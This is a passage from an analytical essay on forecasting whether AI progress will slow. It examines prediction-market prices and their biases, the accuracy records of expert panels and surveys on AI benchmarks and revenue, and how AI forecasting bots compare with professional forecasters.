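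A market can avoid this problem by using a fixed threshold, but the threshold has to be far enough above the current value. In June 2026, Manifold traders gave a 96% chance that METR's 50% horizon would exceed 20 hours by the end of the year. The longest horizon in Globaia's chart was about 17 hours in April. At a doubling time of 129 days, the increase from 17 to 20 hours takes 30 days, and at a quarter of that speed it takes about four months. So the horizon could grow very slowly and still pass the threshold by December.

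The 96% is therefore weak evidence of whether traders expected a slowdown. It depends at least as much on whether METR, which considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, would publish such a figure.

Traders were similarly confident about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best score on its most difficult tier was 18.8% in December 2025. By June 2026, traders gave a 98.9% chance that some model would reach at least 80% during the year. That threshold was far enough away when the question opened to distinguish fast progress from slow.

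Kalshi's contracts on the top LM Arena score use several thresholds, which is more informative than using one. The price is 79% for a score of 1550 and 43% for 1600, which implies a 36% chance that the top score will end between the two. Linear interpolation between those prices puts the median at about 1590.

A forecaster with a series of such prices for June could compare them with the old trend and estimate the chance that scores will fall short of it. But the LM Arena contracts end less than a month into the window. Another limitation is that the scores measure which answers people prefer. A 50-point lead means voters should choose the higher-scoring model's answer about 57% of the time, which may not match its lead in difficult research or software work.

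Manifold's *If the progress of AI experiences a slowdown before 2030* is a market on what would cause the slowdown, assuming one happens. The prices below date from when 34 people had traded on it.

| Possible cause | Price |
|---|---|
| Diminishing algorithmic advances | 81% |
| Strict regulation | 72% |
| Hardware limitations | 59% |
| Too little training data | 57% |
| Major supply chain disruptions | 49% |
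| Fewer jobs in the field | 23% |
| Deliberately corrupted training data | 14% |

These prices add up to 355% because several causes can be correct at once. They do not measure how likely a slowdown is. A trader who thought a slowdown before 2030 had a 2% chance could still give regulation 72%, assuming hardly anything else would be strong enough to cause one.

The settlement rule pushes prices towards 50%, because the creator settles an option at 50% by default if it is ambiguous whether that cause contributed. If a trader sees a 50% chance of an ambiguous result, and a 10% chance that the cause contributed if the result is clear, the fair price is 30% (0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10%). The question is useful as a list of explanations, but its percentages are weak evidence for any forecast that closes in June.

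### Bets on a crash

Some people who expect a slowdown bet on an AI market crash instead, because revenue and share prices are easier to check than capability. In one such bet on the Effective Altruism Forum, between Remmelt and Marcus, Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, while Marcus gave him about 4%.

The odds two people agree on for a bet do not show what either of them believes. If Remmelt pays Marcus *p* dollars for a contract that returns one dollar after a crash, Remmelt expects to gain 0.25 − *p*, because he puts the chance of a crash at 25%. Marcus puts it at 4%, so he expects to gain *p* − 0.04. Both expect a profit at any price between 4 and 25 cents, so they could agree on 10 cents even though neither thinks the chance of a crash is 10%.

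It is unclear whether the bet has been settled. The evidence from autumn 2026 favours Marcus, since Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $81 billion and Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year. A bet tied to revenue can stay in his favour for a while even as investors lose confidence, because customers may keep paying after share prices fall.

Polymarket traders were closer to Marcus than to Remmelt, though over a different period. On 10 October, with 82 days left in the market, they gave a 6% chance that the AI bubble would burst by the end of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). At the same daily risk, the chance over 208 days would be about 14.5%.

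The 14.5% estimate is close to the 15% chance of a funding collapse in the earlier example, which added only 1.5 percentage points to the probability of a slowdown. The estimate is rough because the meaning of "burst" depends on Polymarket's rules and the risk in October may differ from the risk in spring. But even doubling it would add only about three points to the probability of a slowdown.

### Thin trading

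Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) points out that markets are more accurate when they have more bettors. Public prediction markets now handle billions of dollars a month, but little of that money goes to questions about AI pauses. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* column found that sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume at the time.

Kalshi's page showed a total volume of $27,258 for AIPAUSE in February 2026, 14 months after trading began, but ClearMarket listed only about $5,000 in June. The larger figure may value each contract at the dollar it might pay, while the smaller one counts what traders paid. In that case, the two would match at an average price of about 18 cents. Either way, the amount is tiny. CNA's *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* reports that a single Polymarket question on the date of Anthropic's stock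 market listing had drawn $6 million by 28 October.

A wrong price can last in such a small market because traders earn little by correcting it. Suppose a well-informed trader in June thought AIPAUSE had a 50% chance and could buy 500 contracts at an average of 12 cents before the price rose too far. She would spend $60 and expect a profit of $190. That is an excellent return, but not much money for reading the terms, following four companies and waiting until January.

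Larger markets on AI attract traders who research their bets. By August 2025, traders were spending around $20 million a month on AI questions, according to Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses*. One trader noticed that others had misread a leaderboard after the release of GPT-5, bought contracts on Google's Gemini at about 40 cents and sold them at 87 cents. Another searched Google's apps for changes that might reveal an upcoming model. Even in these markets, a few posts by Elon Musk drove the price of a bet on his company's Grok model up more than fivefold within hours, before it fell nearly all the way back.

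A thin market is also cheap to manipulate. Kalshi's terms set a position accountability level of $25,000 per trader for AIPAUSE, nearly as much as the total volume shown in February. Someone who wanted headlines about a coming pause could probably have pushed the price much higher with a few hundred dollars. In July 2026, Faster, Please!'s *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown* suggested that prediction market prices could be a sign of a slowdown. Before treating such prices as evidence, a forecaster should check how much money it would have taken to move them.

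### Inside knowledge

A company decides for itself whether to pause, so some of its employees will know before anyone else. Kalshi bars employees of its source agencies, and anyone with important non-public information, from trading AIPAUSE. The ban covers staff at the four AI companies and journalists at the *Times*, which is one of the sources.

Enforcing such bans is difficult. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information. In July 2026, a White House teleprompter operator made more than $100,000 on Kalshi from bets tied to Donald Trump's speeches, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*.

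Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading should make prices more accurate, even though it is bad for the other traders. The argument is a good one when the market is large. The ban on insider trading, where it works, keeps out the people who know most. If OpenAI employees had bought AIPAUSE contracts in July, the price would have risen and outsiders would have learned of the pause weeks earlier.

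But an employee may be able to cause the event as well as predict it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates Kalshi, objected to some contracts on what people will say because the outcome depends on one person's conduct and outsiders may be unable to verify it. In November it asked Kalshi to halt such markets on Trump, and Kalshi complied. AIPAUSE has a similar weakness, though the regulator was not discussing AI. A manager with a large bet could pause a minor project "for safety reasons", and outsiders would struggle to show that the reason was false.

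Requiring a newspaper report makes it harder for a trivial pause to count, since such a pause is unlikely to be news. Requiring the pause to last a minimum length of time or to cover a company's most capable models would work better, because neither depends on what editors find interesting.

### Disputed outcomes

Even a heavily traded market can end in a dispute over wording. In March 2026, Polymarket opened a market on when Anthropic would release Claude Mythos, which drew nearly $3 million in trades. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a more restricted model from the same family. Polymarket then added a rule that any model officially described as "Mythos-class" would count, according to Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos*. The rule angered traders who had bet on other dates and thought a more limited model should not qualify.

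Two exchanges can also settle bets on the same event differently. During the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics but did not audibly sing. Traders had spent $47.3 million on Kalshi's question about who would perform, and more than $10 million on Polymarket's, according to Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*. Polymarket decided that she had performed. Kalshi essentially gave refunds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

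According to Astral Codex Ten, the exchanges have handled disputes as well as they could. Even if that is true, a forecaster has to choose a probability before anyone knows how the exchange will rule. "Pause" is at least as ambiguous as "perform", and Kalshi's terms let Kalshi determine the payouts if it cannot establish the outcome. If it handled a disputed pause as it handled the dispute over Cardi B's dance, people who had correctly bet on the pause might get little more than their money back.

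## How accurate forecasts of AI milestones have been

Prediction market traders tend to pay too much for contracts on unlikely events, especially when the closing date is months away. Expert panels have usually underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. People who follow AI closely have predicted benchmark results more accurately, but their revenue forecasts were far off. Nearly all these forecasts cover years of fast progress, so they are a weak test of whether anyone can foresee a slowdown.

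### Prices of unlikely events

Economists have known since the 1940s that bets on unlikely outcomes tend to earn less than bets on likely ones, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found this bias in more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi. Prices were informative and became more accurate as contracts neared closing, but contracts below 10 cents paid out far less often than buyers needed to break even.

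The bias is strongest at the lowest prices. jonbecker analysed 72.1 million Kalshi trades in *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* and found that contracts priced at 5 cents paid out 4.18% of the time. People who bought Yes at 1 cent could expect to lose 41% of their money, which means those contracts paid out only about 0.6% of the time.

The size of the bias on Polymarket depends on how purchases are weighted. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, with a 95% interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. The average loss is 6% if every contract counts equally, but the average becomes a 4% gain if all the contracts in one event, such as those on each candidate in an election, count as one.

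The results differ because long shots did worse in events with many contracts. AI markets often have one contract for each company or leaderboard threshold. In Polymarket's technology category, which is broader than AI, purchases below 10 cents lost 21% per contract on average (95% interval 6% to 36%). By that estimate, an 8-cent contract is worth about 6 cents.

The bias is an average, so it is a poor guide to any particular contract. For example, cutting the June 2026 price of Kalshi's research-pause contract by a fifth would have moved it further from the outcome.

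### Contracts with distant closing dates

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined how calibration changes as the closing date approaches, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The method fits this equation to prices and outcomes:

ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *a* + *b* · ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the price as a fraction of a dollar, *q* is how often contracts at that price pay out, and *a* measures any general lean towards Yes or No. If *a* is zero and the slope *b* is 1, prices are perfectly calibrated. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so contracts on unlikely events cost too much and contracts on likely events cost too little.

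On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before. For political contracts, the slope more than a month before closing was 1.73. The table shows what these slopes imply if *a* is zero.

| Price | Chance with the average slope | Chance with the political slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 10 cents | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| 20 cents | 13.8% | 8.3% |
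| 40 cents | 36.9% | 33.1% |

A contract on a government-imposed halt would probably behave like other political contracts. A contract on a company pause or a benchmark score fits none of Le's six Kalshi categories, so the average slope is a better, though rough, guide. Le estimated that about half of the variation in slopes between groups of contracts is noise.

Larger trades are not always better calibrated. In Kalshi's political markets, trades of more than 100 contracts had a calibration slope of 1.74, further from the ideal of 1 than the slope of 1.19 for single-contract trades. This pattern did not hold up reliably on Polymarket, so it may be particular to Kalshi.

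The cost of locking money up, noted earlier, explains part of the bias. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) treats the price as a discounted probability:

price = *D* × probability

*D* is at most 1 and falls as settlement gets further away. If traders want a return of 10% a year, a contract that is certain to pay one dollar in 208 days is worth 94.7 cents. So if an event has no chance of happening by 30 June, the No contract could trade at 94.7 cents on 4 December and the Yes contract at 5.3 cents. If traders want only 4%, the Yes contract could still trade at 2.2 cents.

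Buying the expensive side of a bet ties up more money until the bet settles, so the cost of waiting deters traders most from that side. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes how this pushes prices towards 50%. It cites a 2013 study of more than 500,000 transactions on the exchange Intrade, which found that prices were less accurate when the closing date was further away. Paying interest on open positions should reduce the problem, so it is worth checking whether an exchange does this.

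If traders on the No side set the price of an unlikely event, the probability of Yes is

P(Yes) = 1 − (1 − price) / *D*

A price of 10 cents implies a probability of 5.0% at a required return of 10%, and Le's average slope gives 5.2%. The close match is partly luck, because the 10% return is an assumption. It still shows that the two corrections overlap, so a forecaster who applied both would correct for much of the same bias twice.

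### The 2022 tournament

Forecasting panels avoid the cost of tied-up money, but their members can still be wrong about AI. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts on topics such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 now have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

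Four of those outcomes were about AI performance. Three involved benchmarks: MATH, which consists of competition math problems; MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam described earlier; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The fourth was when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
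|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four, the superforecasters by more. They overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

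Across all the resolved questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

This result partly reflects the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Assuming no change would have forecast AI benchmarks poorly. The success of trend extrapolation is more useful for a slowdown question, because it means that anyone who expects a trend to change within a few months needs evidence for that view.

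### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025 it asked respondents to predict the best accuracy any model would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

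The experts' forecast was about five years too slow on this measure, but the measure is coarse because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, including only two that no model had solved before. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so it was too low by about three.

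A survey in April and May 2026 asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos.

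These forecasts implied a slowdown, though the panel may not have intended one. To grow from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of December, the 80% horizon would have to double about every 216 days. If it had kept doubling every 129 days, it would have reached about 5.9 hours.

Anthropic had been holding Mythos back since February, so the model that nearly met the year-end forecasts existed before the survey opened. The panel's early miss was therefore partly a mistake about what companies had already built, which makes it weaker evidence about the speed of research than it seems.

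Respondents to the same survey forecast when a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. At a doubling time of 129 days, the horizon would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in about six months. These forecasts therefore look late, although METR may struggle to measure such a long horizon reliably.

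Nobody can yet score the panel's dates for general AI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected this agreement by 2050, and superforecasters expected it by 2047. The panel used a demanding definition, under which an AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

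Questions about what a panel will later agree on are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after the blogger titotal identified a problem with how it presented one such question.

Forecasters who are accurate about the next year have not been shown to be more accurate than others over longer periods. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of risk by 2100. A panellist's predicted date for general AI is therefore weak evidence about progress before June.

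### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI trends, surveyed people who follow the field more closely. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 2025). Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

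Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
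| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who called computers or technology the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Scores were higher than forecast by 20 percentage points on Cybench and almost 13 on OSWorld, but seven points lower on SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents forecast too low a score on Cybench partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which would attract scrutiny.

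Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result, but only 58% did for revenue. The survey had given an outdated revenue figure from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, but even a forecast that revenue would triple from there, to $19.2 billion, would have been too low, because it grew almost fivefold.

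In December 2024, while the survey was running, OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 went from about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement to about 10% above it afterwards, which showed how quickly people can overreact to a surprise. Forecasters who open a slowdown question on 4 December 2026, shortly after two record scores, could make the same mistake.

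The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could settle the question about it. A question about whether a company will pause could become impossible to settle in the same way, because the company can change the terms the question relies on.

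### How named forecasters did

The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came third out of 413 in the survey, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford came 14th. Among the AI Futures Project's staff, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st, according to its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

Larsen and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress exceeded the median forecast, and on public concern, which grew less than most people expected. They did worst on RE-Bench, and Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, in both cases by predicting faster progress than occurred.

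Their high ranks mildly support the scenario's view of the near term but are little evidence about its later events. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results no better than people who expected it later, and the difference between the two groups was small enough to be chance.

Cotra came third even though several of her forecasts were wrong, because most people made larger errors overall. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also expected revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure.

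### First results for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January and had questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. The answers depend on end-of-year figures, so as of 4 December the forecasts cannot be given final scores. Cotra's published forecasts allow an early comparison.

She expected the best ECI score to rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, almost exactly matching the trend of 15.5 points a year that she cited. The record reached 174 on 9 November, five points above her forecast with seven weeks of the year left. Extending the trend would have given too low a forecast, though closer than the forecast of a panel that expected growth to slow.

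Her median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion. Anthropic alone had reached $81 billion by November, so this could also prove too low. She expected METR's longest 50% time horizon to be 24 hours, which is longer than METR can reliably measure.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. By her definition, this would mean the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. METR found in November that Anthropic's researchers still used models mainly as assistants, so this looks unlikely by then.

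### Do forecasters underestimate AI progress?

The evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress is strongest for broad expert panels forecasting benchmarks. In 2022 both groups underestimated all four results, and in 2025 the LEAP experts underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey, who were closer to the field, were nearly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Cotra's forecasts were mostly too high.

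Interim results make forecasters appear to underestimate AI progress more than they do. Because a benchmark record can only rise, a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low as early as January but cannot prove too high until the year is over. Early checks of a panel's forecasts will therefore find underestimates first, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in both LEAP surveys.

Forecasts of AI adoption and policy have a different record from forecasts of benchmarks. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 predictions that the State of AI Report, an annual review, has made since 2018 and graded a year later. It records 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Ten of the 18 research predictions came true, but only five of the 14 on policy and geopolitics did.

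Of the 23 incorrect predictions, 22 were of events that had not happened by the deadline, such as a major retailer making more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents, or an elected politician backing rules for AI laboratories like those for biosafety laboratories. The other was that investment in humanoid robots would fall, but it more than doubled.

Most errors in a list of striking events will be events that fail to occur, and the review's writers did not attach probabilities, so its misses do not show that they are too optimistic about AI in general. The pattern of misses is still a useful warning about policy, where one of the review's correct predictions was that global governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments. Someone forecasting a binding halt should expect governments to take longer than a plausible story suggests.

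| Kind of forecast | Usual error | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low, especially among broad panels | SWE-bench Verified in 2025 |
| Company revenue | Much too low | None among these forecasts |
| Use of AI and public concern | Too high | Several correct predictions about AI start-ups |
| Policy events within a year | Too high | Competition inquiries into Microsoft and OpenAI |
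| Dates of general AI | Not yet known | |

### Many questions, few independent tests

The record contains many forecasts but far fewer separate tests of judgement, because one strong model can raise several benchmark scores at once. When OpenAI announced o3, the reported score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55% to 72%, and the FrontierMath score rose even more sharply. Whether a forecaster had expected such a model would have determined how accurate they looked on both questions.

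Suppose the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ. For estimating a forecaster's average error, *n* such questions are worth about as much as this number of unrelated ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between benchmarks, the five in the AI 2025 survey provide as much information as 1.7 independent questions. Adding 95 more benchmarks would raise that number only to 2.0. Having 421 respondents does not raise it, because they all forecast the same year.

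How badly the superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament depends on whether its four AI results were related. If they were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, which would be a damning failure. But if a single burst of progress caused all four, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability they gave to the least likely one. They would still have done badly, but people who make many forecasts should expect an occasional surprise of that size.

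There is even less evidence about how accurate forecasts of slowdowns are. If one forecaster gives a slowdown a 5% chance in each half-year and another gives it 10%, four half-years without a slowdown favour the first by a factor of only 1.24 (0.95⁴ / 0.90⁴). It would take about 43 half-years without a slowdown, or more than 21 years, to favour the first by a factor of ten.

A long run of accurate benchmark forecasts cannot show that a forecaster would notice a turning point, because someone who always extended the trend would have scored well in most of these exercises but would miss the first real slowdown. The record supports using the trend as a starting point, but forecasters can't use it to tell a 5% chance of a slowdown from a 10% one.

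### AI forecasters

AI models can now make forecasts too, and can answer far more questions than a human panel. Companies usually add a scaffold, software that guides a frontier model through searches, calculations and several drafts of a forecast. Testing these programs on past events is risky because the model's training data or searches may include the outcome. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

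In spring 2025, Metaculus held a tournament in which 54 bot-makers competed on 348 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 96 of the same questions, and their combined forecasts clearly beat those of the best bots. In June 2026, the best model on Metaculus's leaderboard scored 19.54, compared with 36.00 for the professionals. The models on the leaderboard ran without the elaborate scaffolds that companies sell.

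Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the best scaffolded programs would score about 31 on the same scale and match the professionals in about six months. That would be January 2027, early in the forecasting window. The date could easily be wrong because the estimate extends one trend and adds a fixed bonus for scaffolding.

Bots and people have had close results in live forecasting competitions, but the results are noisy. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about 50 questions, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. By July the same bot was around 40th in the summer contest. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that contest and a 95% chance that one would win before 2030.

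Good Judgment, a company that sells human superforecasts, disputes some claims about how soon AI will overtake people. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), it objects that the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a LEAP survey made superforecasters sound more "bullish" than the full report did. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but so do the AI start-ups. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his program had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Even if that is true, the profit may be due more to how many small markets a program can search than to its judgement on any one of them.

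AI systems that make forecasts have been tested mostly on questions about elections, conflicts and other events, with deadlines months away. A slowdown in AI is a less familiar subject, and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were worse than experts at predicting AI benchmark results. An AI system that matched superforecasters could have the same weakness.

Astral Codex Ten asked two of these programs for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's program gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Such programs usually rely on the same few frontier models and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The question as reported had no closing date, so their estimates imply an even lower chance of such a treaty by 30 June.
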